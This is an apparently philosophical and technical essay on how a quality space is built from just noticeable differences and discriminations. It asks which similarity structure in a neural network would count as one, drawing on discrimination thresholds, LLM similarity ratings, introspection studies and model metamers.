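# Which similarity structure inside a neural network would count as its quality space

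## What is a quality space, and how do discriminations fix it?

A quality space orders the qualities a creature senses, such as colours, pitches or tastes, so that more similar qualities are closer together. In the standard example, colours vary in hue, saturation (roughly, vividness) and brightness, so a three-dimensional map can give each colour its own place. Orange lies between red and yellow on this map, far from turquoise. The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out to draw such maps for every family of sensed qualities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*.

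Philosophers want these maps because a single quality is very hard to describe on its own. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that no objective account could capture what a conscious experience is like, and people who agree with him often resort to saying that you have to see red to know what it is like. A map describes red by its relations to other colours, and one person can explain those relations to another.

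Austen Clark (2000) argues in *A Theory of Sentience* that the points in a quality space are qualities, not stimuli (the light, sound or pressure that reaches the sense organ). Light of 600 nanometres falls between light of 580 and light of 620, but that does not explain why orange falls between yellow and red. This is because physically different mixtures of light, known as metamers, can all look the same orange, and they do not lie between the red-looking and yellow-looking mixtures in any physical sense. Clark also distinguishes the redness that an apple appears to have from the mental quality, which is the property of the viewer's sensory state that makes the apple look red.

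### Building the map from just noticeable differences

David Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, builds a quality space from what a perceiver can tell apart. He starts from the premise that a person can tell two stimuli apart only if they produce different mental qualities. A full record of which stimuli a person can tell apart is therefore also a record of the qualities that person can have.

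A quality space is built from just noticeable differences, or JNDs. Two stimuli are one JND apart for a person who can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. Because perception is noisy, experimenters present each pair many times and count it as discriminated if the person signals a difference on a large enough share of the trials, sometimes 50 per cent and sometimes more. The signal can be a considered judgement, a forced guess, or a priming effect, in which a stimulus that the person does not report seeing still alters the response to a later one.

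An experimenter takes any colour sample and varies it physically by the smallest noticeable amount, in every way that it can vary. This gives a first ring of neighbours. Repeating the procedure from each neighbour extends the map, in as many dimensions as the variations require. Eventually some change yields a stimulus that the person cannot perceive, which marks the edge of the space. The result is a map of physical stimuli. Rosenthal then uses the same map for mental qualities, with each place standing for the quality that lets the person tell the stimulus at that place from its neighbours.

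The distance between two samples in a quality space is the number of just noticeable differences (JNDs) between them. Rosenthal holds that "there is no measure of similarity or difference other than number of JNDs". Suppose a viewer looking at grey patches needs a change of 2 units of luminance to notice a difference at the dark end of the scale and 5 units at the light end. Patches at 10 and 20 units are then five JNDs apart, and patches at 30 and 40 are two JNDs apart, although the physical gap is the same. When colours vary in several dimensions, many chains of JNDs connect the same two samples, and the natural reading is that the shortest chain gives the distance.

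Fixing the identity of a quality requires much less than fixing its distance from other qualities. On Rosenthal's account, a quality is whatever property enables the perceiver to tell a stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours, so the identity of a shade of red does not depend on its relations to every green and blue. The same local criterion separates the senses. No sound is one just noticeable difference (JND) from any colour, because bringing the two physically closer would never make them indistinguishable.

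Rosenthal concedes that building a space this way would take far too long in practice. Laboratories instead use multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that arranges points to fit many judgements of the form "this sample is more like that one than like the other". Rosenthal accepts the method as a shortcut to the space that JNDs define in principle. Strictly, each space describes one person at one time, because what people can tell apart varies from person to person and from day to day.

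### The rival foundation: judged similarity

Many other theorists treat judged similarity among the qualities themselves as the foundation. Rosenthal places Clark among them, citing Clark's rule that the definition of a quality should "mention no stimuli". But that rule only bars particular stimuli from the *definition* of a quality. The evidence for how qualities are ordered still comes from stimuli, from which ones match, which ones people can discriminate, and which of two is more like a third. Clark has a good reason for the rule. When people pick out the green chip that looks neither yellowish nor bluish, each person reliably picks the same chip again, but different people pick different chips. Only the pattern of relations is common to them all, so Clark defines orange by its place in the whole pattern, between red and yellow and unlike turquoise. Clark still disagrees with Rosenthal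 in admitting judgements of relative similarity as well as discriminations, and in drawing on all the other qualities to define any one.

Rosenthal objects to judged similarity mostly because an experimenter can present the same stimulus again and check the answer, but cannot present the same mental quality again. The only independent check on a person's report about mental qualities is what that person can discriminate. Rosenthal also cites experiments in which people matched colours less accurately and more slowly when told to attend to how the colours looked rather than to the colour of the object.

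An experiment by Diana Raffman, described in Rosenthal's *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023), supports the same conclusion. Viewers saw neighbouring patches that were either identical or differed by less than a conscious JND. When they judged two patches the same, they adjusted a disk to match both. Their settings shifted with the wavelengths of the patches, so their matches reflected differences that they had missed when judging. Rosenthal takes this as evidence that discrimination is finer than appearance. It means that the number of JNDs depends on which response the experimenter counts, a complication that also arises when the method is applied to machines.

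The meaning of relative similarity may also be unclear in harder cases. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but is red more like turquoise or like forest green? Animals without language cannot answer such questions, but trainers can teach them to respond differently to different stimuli. Discrimination tests have the same advantage for studying artificial networks, since an experimenter can look for differences in a network's responses without relying on any report about inner similarity.

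Holger Lyre objects that JNDs provide only pairwise judgments, which cannot put experiences in order. Rosenthal replies that a quality's appearance is how things seem when one perceives a certain type of stimulus, so the order among stimuli also applies to appearances. A more direct answer is to look at how pairwise judgments combine.

### Matching, and why regions may serve better than points

Matching is not transitive. Patch x may match patch y, and y may match z, while x and z look different, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Clark, following Goodman, treats this as the source of the order among qualities. The judgments place y between x and z, even though subjects only judged pairs "same" or "different".

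If x matches y and y matches z, but the viewer can tell x from z, then matching patches cannot always share a quality, because x and z would share it too. Goodman also showed that being one JND apart is not symmetrical. If grey 25 is the nearest lighter grey that a viewer can tell from grey 20, and grey 22 is the nearest darker grey that the viewer can tell from 25, then 25 is one JND from 20. But 20 is not one JND from 25, because the viewer can also tell 22 from 25, and 22 is closer.

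Rosenthal is not much troubled by this, because very fine measurements of natural phenomena often show such irregularities, there are standard ways to adjust for them, and qualities that rest on statistical thresholds may simply overlap. This seems right about experimental noise but less convincing about transitivity, since any perceiver with a fixed threshold would produce the x, y, z pattern even under perfect measurement. Graff (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, rejects the pattern itself, at least for how things look, because if two things look the same, then the way they look is the same, and so looking the same must be transitive. Another solution is to count two stimuli as the same only if every third stimulus that matches one also matches the other, which makes the relation transitive by construction.

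Andrew Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* changes the geometry instead. The standard model represents qualities as points, with zero distance only between identical qualities. Lee argues that points cannot capture precision. A person looking straight at an object may see it as crimson, but at the edge of vision may see it merely as red, and no single point on the colour map stands for "merely red". Lee therefore represents each quality by a region, with larger regions for less precise qualities. Two stimuli are strongly discriminable when their regions do not touch, and weakly discriminable when they partly overlap. Weak indiscriminability is transitive but strong indiscriminability is not, which seems to allow for both Goodman's observation and Graff's principle.

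The overlaps also give a rough prediction of when the x, y, z pattern will occur. Lee defines overlap as the size of the shared part divided by the average size of the two regions, and proposes that the probability of the pattern follows

overlap(A,B) × overlap(B,C) × (1 − overlap(A,C)).

If A runs from 0 to 10 on some scale, B from 6 to 16 and C from 12 to 22, this gives 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. Lee allows that the true relation may only rise and fall with this product, rather than equal it.

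Distance is harder to define between regions than between points. The shortest distance between two overlapping regions is zero, even though the qualities differ. Averaging the distances between their points fails too, because a region would then have a nonzero distance from itself. Lee instead averages the distances from each region to the part of the other that lies outside it, weighting by the size of those parts, so that the distance is zero only when the regions coincide. Rosenthal adopts the regions, using each one to represent a set of physically distinct stimuli that the perceiver cannot tell apart.

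### Networks, layers and activations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. It turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer typically multiplies and adds the numbers from the previous layer according to its weights, then applies another simple operation to the result. The list of numbers a layer computes for one input is called an activation, written h. Just as two numbers mark a point on a plane, an activation of a thousand numbers marks a point in a thousand-dimensional space. The output is often a set of probabilities, called the output distribution. For instance, a language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next.

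Since activations are points, the distances between them are easy to measure, and one common proposal is that these distances already are the network's similarity space. This is only one candidate, meaning a similarity structure in a network that someone might propose as its quality space. Other candidates come from the network's outputs, from small models that researchers train afterwards to read activations, or from how training on one input changes the response to another.

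Clark argues that sensory states must have at least as much structure as the discriminations that depend on them, because these states stand between stimulus and response, and information lost there cannot be recovered later. Similarly, a switch with four wires cannot connect six people. The same limit applies to any layer of a network through which every route from input to output runs. The argument sets a minimum amount of structure but doesn't rule out more. Clark thinks it unparsimonious to suppose extra structure in a creature's sensory states, but parsimony has little force in a network, where researchers can read every activation and see whether the extra structure is there.

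None of this requires that a network have mental qualities. The question is which of its structures would be its quality space if it had one. Few people would credit a machine with mental qualities just because it sorts ripe fruit from unripe, although that is also discrimination. Consciousness is a separate matter. Rosenthal holds that mental qualities can occur unconsciously, partly because people guess the colours of masked stimuli with over 80 per cent accuracy while reporting that they do not see them.

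### Four tests for a candidate

1. The zero-distance test: two inputs lie at zero distance exactly where the network cannot discriminate them.
2. The JND test: distance grows with the number of JNDs between inputs.
3. The redescription test: the structure stays the same under redescriptions that alter nothing the network does.
4. The use test: the network itself uses the structure.

The zero-distance test and the JND test come from Rosenthal's construction. A candidate fails the zero-distance test if it is too fine, with gaps between inputs that the network cannot tell apart, or too coarse, with no gap between inputs that it can. The JND test is also needed because a measure that gave 0 to every indiscriminable pair and 1 to every other pair would pass the zero-distance test without showing which differences are large. The JND test requires distance to increase with the number of JNDs, but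 not necessarily in proportion, because Clark has pointed out that JNDs vary in size. Rosenthal considers that variation minor. Experiments would have to determine whether small discriminable steps in a network add up to its larger differences at all.

The redescription test and the use test come from debates about what it takes for a structure to represent something, and someone who holds another theory may reject them. Among the activations (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2), the nearest to (0,0) is (1,0). If we multiply the first number of every activation by ten, and divide by ten the weights that the next layer applies to it, every output stays the same, but the nearest to (0,0) is now (0,2). Rosenthal's map does not change, because the network still makes the same discriminations. Someone who identifies a quality with the inner state itself, whatever that state does, could answer that the rescaling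 has changed the qualities and that the redescription test is therefore wrong.

The use test fits less well with Rosenthal's view. A researcher could fill a table with the number of JNDs between every pair of inputs to a network. The table would pass the other tests by construction, yet no step of the network's computation would depend on it. Anyone who thinks a structure belongs to a system only if the system uses it will also require an internal arrangement whose distances affect what later layers compute. A follower of Rosenthal may see no need for this. Clark observes that a person who sees a shade of red need not see it as having coordinates in a colour space, even though the shade has them. On that view, the table already describes the network's quality space, and a search inside the network would show how it makes its discriminations without changing what the space is.

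## What counts as a discrimination made by a network?

Rosenthal's construction starts from pairs of stimuli that a perceiver cannot tell apart. If any difference in activation counts as a discrimination, a neural network seems to have no such pairs, and so no just noticeable differences to count. A trained network is usually deterministic, so the same input gives the same activation every time. Changing one pixel of an image by the smallest step the file format allows will nearly always change the activation, if only in a late decimal place. For language models, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different activations, so the prompt can be recovered from the activation.

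People avoid this problem because their senses are noisy. The same grey patch produces a somewhat different response in the brain each time, so two similar patches produce overlapping ranges of responses. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks* that how well one can tell two inputs apart depends on how much the responses overlap, not just on the gap between the average responses. A threshold for a network needs noise, or something that plays the same role. A researcher can look for noise already in the network, add some, or give the network a task it can fail.

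### d-prime and the three-state example

Psychologists measure this kind of overlap with a quantity called d-prime, the gap between two average responses divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the responses around each average:

d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ

If one tone produces an average response of 10 and another an average of 13, and the standard deviation is 2 for each, d-prime is 1.5.

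Another measure is best single-sample accuracy. Suppose someone receives a single response, knows how likely each of two inputs is to produce it, and has to say which input it came from. The best strategy is to name the input more likely to give that response. When the responses follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves of equal spread, this strategy is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A d-prime of 0 gives 50 per cent, which is guessing, 1 gives 69 per cent and 2 gives 84 per cent. For responses that come in separate kinds, such as words, the formula is

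accuracy = 1/2 + 1/4 × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the two inputs.

Both measures require a reader, meaning a person or system that tells the inputs apart using the responses. The choice of reader matters a lot, as a toy network with three inputs shows. One layer holds two numbers, h1 and h2. Input A gives the activation (1, 1), B gives (1.5, 1) and C gives (1, 1.8). The network answers "yes" with probability p = sigmoid(4h1 − 4), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. B gives "yes" with probability 0.88. A and C both give 0.5, because p does not depend on h2. A reader who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell A from C, although their activations differ.

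Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to both numbers and a reader sees the noisy activation. A and B are 0.5 apart, so their d-prime is 0.5/0.5 = 1.0. A and C are 0.8 apart, so their d-prime is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and A is easier to tell from C than from B. A reader who instead sees one sampled output can tell A from B with an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/4 × (0.38 + 0.38), or about 69 per cent, but can only guess between A and C.

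| What the reader sees | Best accuracy, A or B | Best accuracy, A or C |
|---|---|---|
| The exact activation | 100% | 100% |
| One activation, noise of 0.5 on both numbers | 69% | 79% |
| One activation, noise of 0.5 on h1 and 1.0 on h2 | 69% | 66% |
| One sampled output | 69% | 50% |
| Ten sampled outputs | 92% | 50% |

Which of the two pairs is easier to tell apart depends on the reader. A and B come out at 69 per cent for both readers only by coincidence. More samples do not help the reader of outputs tell A from C, because both produce the same distribution of outputs. This network never behaves differently for A and C, so the zero-distance test, which concerns what the network can discriminate, favours the reader of outputs here. If the network had a second output that depended on h2, it could discriminate C from A, so the answer depends on which outputs one counts as the network's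 behaviour.

### Where the noise could come from

The easiest option is to assume Gaussian noise on the activations, which Duong and colleagues note is common in both neuroscience and deep learning. But with equal noise in every direction, d-prime is just the straight-line distance between activations divided by a constant, so the assumption already fixes the geometry. Doubling the noise on h2 makes C harder to tell from A than B is, as the third row of the table shows, and nothing about the network determines which noise is right. The measure also fails the redescription test. If we multiply h2 by ten and leave the noise alone, no output changes, but the d-prime for A and C goes from 1.6 to 16.

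Some networks have noise of their own. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs, represents each input as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point. The overlap between the distributions for two inputs is then a property of the network, and a researcher can estimate it by running each input many times.

Limited numerical precision is a less arbitrary source of a threshold than assumed noise, because the computer actually loses small differences. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in large models, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart, so 1.001 and 1.002 both become 1. This threshold is extremely fine, with B 64 steps from A and C about 102. It also depends more on the format than on the network. Between 2 and 4 the steps are twice as wide, and in the 32-bit format they are about 65,000 times narrower. Two copies of a network in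 different formats could give practically the same answers but have hugely different numbers of JNDs between the same two inputs.

Sampling from the output distribution is a better criterion, at least for language models, which normally produce text by sampling one word or word fragment at a time. Two inputs are then discriminable to the extent that they give the model different output probabilities. This criterion requires choosing a temperature and a number of samples. The temperature is a setting that divides the scores behind the probabilities, and raising it makes sampling more random. In the toy network, a temperature of 0.5 raises the accuracy for A and B to 74 per cent, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 62 per cent. Telling a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.51 with 75 per cent accuracy takes about 4,500 samples, and a reader with enough samples could detect any difference in probability.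 For very small changes, a quantity called Fisher information determines how many samples are needed. So sampling gives a threshold only once someone has fixed the number of samples, much as human JNDs depend on an agreed success rate.

A deterministic network can also show a threshold when the stimuli vary. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) tested a trained image model on pairs of charts whose displayed correlations differed by a known amount. It simulated 100 participants by generating new charts for each, with 400 pairs at every starting correlation. It then fitted a curve of accuracy against the size of the difference and set the JND at the difference where the model was right 75 per cent of the time. The thresholds came close to the human average. The model had no noise, but two charts with the same correlation can scatter their points differently, and this variation affected its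 accuracy as noise affects a person's. A JND found this way therefore depends on both the model and the stimuli.

Without any such source, researchers sometimes take the threshold from people. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 vision encoders (networks that turn images into activations) with human colour discrimination. Around each of 18 reference colours, the researchers sampled 500 colours, half of them inside the region that people cannot tell from the reference. They counted as the encoder's region the 250 colours whose activations were closest in angle to that of the reference. The encoder's region is therefore always the same size as the human one, so the comparison can show a difference in shape but not how finely the encoder discriminates. The best overlap score was about 0.22 out of 1. Picking 250 of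 the 500 colours at random would score about 0.33 on average, so the scores are difficult to interpret even as a comparison of shapes.

### Putting a task to the model

Models that accept several images and a written question can take the same tests as people. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed models an original image and a distorted copy, asked if there was any noticeable difference, and increased the distortion until the model answered yes. Because the answers were unstable, they counted a just noticeable difference only if the model also said yes at the next few levels, and they used a second model to check that the written explanation matched the answer. They then made the distorted image the new reference and repeated the search, which is close to Rosenthal's procedure of stepping outward from neighbour to neighbour.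 They treat indistinguishability as non-transitive, as Goodman did for people.

The results depend heavily on how readily a model answers yes. In a preliminary test of 16 open models with changes of contrast, ten answered yes in fewer than 5 per cent of cases in the most distorted range, where people notice a change of about 1.4 levels. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered yes in 75 per cent of cases where the change was too slight for people to notice, and in 97 per cent of cases in a middle range. This may reflect very sharp vision or a tendency to answer yes.

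Psychologists include pairs of identical images to separate a subject's ability to tell images apart from its readiness to say yes when asked whether they differ. In the simplest version, they measure that ability as d-prime, which is z(hits) − z(false alarms). Hits are the proportion of different pairs that get a yes, false alarms are the proportion of identical pairs that get a yes, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one model says yes to 97 per cent of different pairs and 90 per cent of identical pairs, and another says yes to 31 per cent and 1 per cent. The first has a d-prime of 0.6 and the second 1.8, so ranking them by yes answers alone would put them in the wrong order.

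An odd-one-out task avoids the word "noticeable". The experimenter presents two identical stimuli and a different one, and the model has to pick the different one. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, so reliably doing better means that the model can discriminate the stimuli. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Akbarinia gave vision networks an odd-one-out task with the colour chips of the World Color Survey, a large study of colour naming across languages. Akbarinia wanted to find the networks' colour categories, so the experiment concerns the boundaries between a few basic colours more than the smallest differences the networks can discriminate.

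If we measure discrimination by tasks, a model discriminates two stimuli when it can detect the difference between them and use it in its answer. This fits Rosenthal's approach well, since both rely on what the subject can do. But a model might fail a task because of the question's wording or its language component rather than its vision. A model that fails one task and passes another has still made the discrimination, so the fairest measure is probably its best performance across several tasks. Raffman's viewers similarly showed finer discrimination in their settings than in their judgements.

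### Asking models how similar things are

In the best-known experiments with language models, researchers asked the models directly how similar two stimuli were. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre (the sound quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin). The models received descriptions instead of the stimuli themselves, so a colour appeared as a hex code such as #FF0000, which gives the amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair.

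The models' best correlations with human data were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. For consonants, the ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.46, so GPT-4 predicted human ratings about as well as other people did. Maps made from the models' ratings showed the colour wheel and a spiral for pitch in which notes an octave apart lie near each other.

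Not all the human data were similarity ratings. For loudness and taste, the researchers started from how often people confused one stimulus with another and converted the confusions into similarities with the formula

s(x,y) = √[ p(x,y) p(y,x) / (p(x,x) p(y,y)) ]

where p(x,y) is the probability of taking x for y. If people identify each of two tones correctly 80 per cent of the time and mistake it for the other 20 per cent of the time, the similarity is 0.25. The formula connects similarity to discrimination without anyone having to judge similarity, and a researcher could apply it to a network's own confusions. It also guarantees that x is as similar to y as y is to x. Judged similarity carries no such guarantee. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which recommends similarity judgements as a way to study these models, also mentions Amos Tversky's argument that human judgements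 break the rules any distance must obey.

Correlations can be high for uninteresting reasons, so Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used a stricter comparison in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. They had similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision for every pair among 93 colours, and they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from hex codes. An algorithm then matched the colours in one set to those in the other without using the labels, by looking for the matching that keeps the distance between any two colours as close as possible to the distance between their partners.

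The matching method paired 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours with the same human colour, against about 1 per cent by chance. GPT-3.5 reached 11.8 per cent. A standard colour formula designed to approximate human vision reached only 4.3 per cent, although its correlation with the human ratings was 0.71, nearly as high as GPT-4's 0.77. People with red-green colour blindness matched people with typical vision on 7.5 per cent of colours. GPT-4's stated colour space was much closer to a typical viewer's than a colour-blind person's was, though GPT-4 had seen only colour codes. Kawakita and colleagues caution that this leaves open whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do.

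### Whose similarities are they?

GPT-4's success at this task is also the best reason to doubt that the ratings describe a similarity structure of its own. Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Engineering Sentience*. They propose that a sensory signal is qualitative only if the agent can use it immediately, it has a place in a similarity structure, and it reflects the agent's own state. A model that rates red as more like pink than like blue may have learned only how colours "are perceived by others", as a person blind from birth can.

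This objection seems right for text-only models. A model that reads hex codes can discriminate #FF0000 from #FF0100, but only as strings of characters. It has no colour discriminations to provide the kind of independent check that Rosenthal wants for people's reports.

Later research suggests that models' answers about similarity often don't match their internal activations. In *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), the activations of even small language models matched human judgements of word similarity well, but only the largest models gave answers that matched as well as their activations did. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) sets a useful standard for self-report. If a model is reporting on itself, its answers should match direct measurements of that model better than they match measurements of a similar model. The models tested did not meet this standard.

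*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models' word choices with their activations. For each of 5,000 nouns, a model repeatedly chose the two most closely related words from a list of 16. The similarities derived from these choices had an average correlation of 0.43 with the similarities between the model's own activations. The correlation was 0.18 for free association, in which the model simply named related words, and 0.74 for the average of the other models' activation similarities. Adding a model's own choices to a prediction that already used the other models raised the share of variance explained by only about 0.02. So the choices contain some information specific to the model, but most of the information they give about its activations is shared with the other models. The study also doesn't compare answers with discriminations,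 and the toy network shows that discriminations can differ from activations.

The objection from Demin and colleagues is weaker against a model that takes images directly. Such a model receives colour patches rather than descriptions of them, its answers can depend on what is in the image, and an experimenter can measure its thresholds in the same modality. But taking images is not enough. When Kawakita and colleagues gave GPT-4 Vision actual colour patches, the match with human ratings was slightly worse than with hex codes. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which was also trained on images, improved on earlier models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour.

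Later tests show that knowledge about the world can override the image. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested three models on greyscale pictures of 708 kinds of object, asking what colour the object in the image was. The right answer was always grey, but the models gave it 15 to 23 per cent of the time.

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated rules with their behaviour. They coloured in between 0 and 100 per cent of the pixels in line drawings, then asked five models what colour each object was and how much of an object must be a given colour to count as that colour. For objects with a typical colour, GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases. Four of the five models named a colour for some objects that had not been coloured at all. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated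 the coloured share accurately, so for these two models, at least, the problem was not a failure to see. For abstract shapes, which have no usual colour, the models' answers resembled those of people. The 173 human participants also misjudged their own thresholds, stating about 60 per cent when they began using the colour name at around 33, but the type of object made no difference to them.

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models gave the illusory answer in 13 per cent of cases or fewer when asked about physical fact. When asked about appearance, they gave it in 71 to 89 per cent of cases, even if the prompt stated the true answer. Demin and colleagues could take this as the models repeating how the figures look to people. However, a person who knows that two lines are equal also says that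 one looks longer, so the results do not settle whether the models are only repeating human descriptions.

Altered figures are a better test. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) found that many models of the time reported an illusion even in figures where, for example, the circles really did differ in size. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models kept the same answer after an edit to the image reversed the correct one. Those models were evidently recognising a famous picture. But in the experiment with Haiku and Sonnet, the stimulus itself drove the answers for 16 of 25 illusions in the best case and 6 in the worst.

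An example in *Engineering Sentience* suggests a more decisive experiment. A colour-blind agent may know that it easily confuses red and brown and that other people see them as quite different. A vision model's own discriminations could likewise differ from what it has learned about human colour vision. An experimenter could measure the model's colour thresholds with an odd-one-out task and find pairs of colours that the model confuses and people do not, or the reverse. The experimenter would then ask the model how similar the colours in each pair are, without naming them or giving their codes. If the ratings followed the model's own confusions, the reply to Demin and colleagues would succeed, at least for those colours. If they followed human vision, they would be evidence about people, and only the thresholds would be evidence about the model.

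## Which inputs does a network treat as the same?

Applying the zero-distance test requires knowing a network's discrimination classes, which are sets of inputs that the network, or one of its layers, treats as the same. Inputs share a class at a layer if they produce the same activation there, and at the output if they produce the same output distribution. In the toy network, A and C are in different classes at the layer but in the same class at the output.

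### Why classes merge with depth

In a feedforward network, each layer computes its activation only from the previous layer's activation. If two inputs produce the same activation at layer 3, they also produce the same activation at layer 4 and every later layer. Classes of inputs that share an activation can therefore merge with depth but never split. This is Clark's argument about sensory states, applied one layer at a time.

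Some common operations give different inputs the same output. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −5 both become 0 and later layers cannot recover the original number.

Many networks have residual connections, which complicate this by carrying a copy of an earlier activation past a layer and adding it to that layer's result. Suppose a layer squares its input, so that 2 and −2 both become 4. If a residual connection then adds the original number, the results are 6 and 2, and the two inputs are distinct again. So classes nest only across stages that every route to the output passes through.

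### One position in a transformer

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or word fragments) and hold a separate activation for each token's position at every layer. An operation called attention lets each position combine information from other positions, and in most language models only from earlier ones. Because of this added information, two inputs that produce the same activation at a position in one layer can produce different activations there in a later layer.

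*The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses the prompt "refund order please" as an example. Before attention, the activation at the final position reflects only "please" and its place in the sequence, so "cancel order please" would produce an identical activation. Attention at that position then puts 30.9 per cent of its weight on "refund", 44.0 per cent on "order" and 25.1 per cent on "please". Because this brings in the first word, the activations for the two prompts now differ.

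Other merges at a single position are permanent. No position can draw on later tokens, so the activation at the first position is the same for every prompt that starts with the same token. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that only the last position has access to the whole prompt. A search for a language model's classes should therefore use either the activations at all positions together, whose classes do nest, or the activation at the last position, which determines the next token.

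### How to make a model metamer

Nobody can list a whole class of inputs that an image network treats as the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Researchers instead look for individual members of a class. A model metamer, named after metameric lights, is an input made to produce nearly the same activation at a chosen layer as a different reference input.

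Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started by recording the activation A that a natural image or sound produced at one stage of a network. They then gave the network random noise, recorded its activation A′, and measured the mismatch as

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. Gradient descent normally trains a network by adjusting its weights to reduce an error. Here the weights stayed fixed, and gradient descent adjusted the noise itself over 24,000 steps, with the maximum step size halving every 3,000 steps. Starting from noise avoided steering the result towards any particular kind of object. The researchers only used stages where all the network's branches come back together, so that a match would carry through to the output.

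The procedure gets close to the target activation but never reaches it, so Feather and colleagues set two conditions for success. The network had to give the metamer the same label as the original, and the match had to be far better than chance. To judge chance, they compared a million random pairs of training examples, using two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 log₁₀ [ Σx² / Σ(x − y)² ]

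where x stands for the numbers in the original's activation and y for those in the metamer's. If the difference between the activations is a tenth as long as the original activation, the ratio is 20 decibels. They discarded any metamer that did not fall outside the range for random pairs on all three measures.

### Can people recognise the metamers?

Feather and colleagues made metamers from ten vision networks and two networks that recognise spoken words. They reasoned that if a network ignores the same differences as people, people should recognise its metamers as the same kind of thing as the originals. In the vision experiments, participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or clock (chance was about 6 per cent). In the auditory experiments, participants heard a two-second clip and identified the word in its middle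 from 793 options.

People recognised the metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, although the networks still recognised the metamers as well as they recognised natural images and sounds. Many of the late metamers looked or sounded like noise. Poor matching did not explain this, because the correlations were generally close to 1 and variation in match quality did not predict recognition. Four vision networks trained without category labels gave similar results. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still could not fully recognise those from late stages.

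The researchers also showed each network's metamers to all the other networks of the same kind. Across 219 stages of vision models and 144 stages of auditory models, the other networks' average success at recognising the metamers closely tracked human success. When people failed to recognise a metamer, other networks usually failed too. This suggests that many of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network rather than required by its task. Human perception may have such peculiarities too, but nobody can make human metamers in this way without full access to a brain's responses.

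Networks can also make finer distinctions than people. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports pairs of images that look the same to people but have very different activations in a model called ImageBind, as well as very different images with almost identical activations. Neither mismatch is a reason to exclude the classes from the network's quality space, which has to follow the network's discriminations rather than ours.

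The recognition task is less strict than Rosenthal's construction, because a person can recognise two pictures as bears and still tell them apart easily. Feather and colleagues chose the recognition task because a person who compares two images can use any difference between them, whereas most of the networks had learned a single task. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) describes a test closer to Rosenthal's. People viewed a scene and then a generated version of it, and the version counted as a metamer if they answered "same". However, their answers depend on what they remember of the first scene as well as on what they can discriminate.

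### How large and how varied are the classes?

Three studies from 2025 looked further at what these classes contain. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller et al., 2025) adjusted each image to match several networks at once, switching to the next network every ten steps. With a group of convolutional networks, other networks labelled even the late-stage metamers correctly about 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with under 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. Metamers made with groups of vision transformers were recognised less often. The study did not test recognition with human participants. An input that matches four networks at once lies in the overlap of their classes, so these images show what the networks have in common but are weak evidence of how far any one network's class extends.

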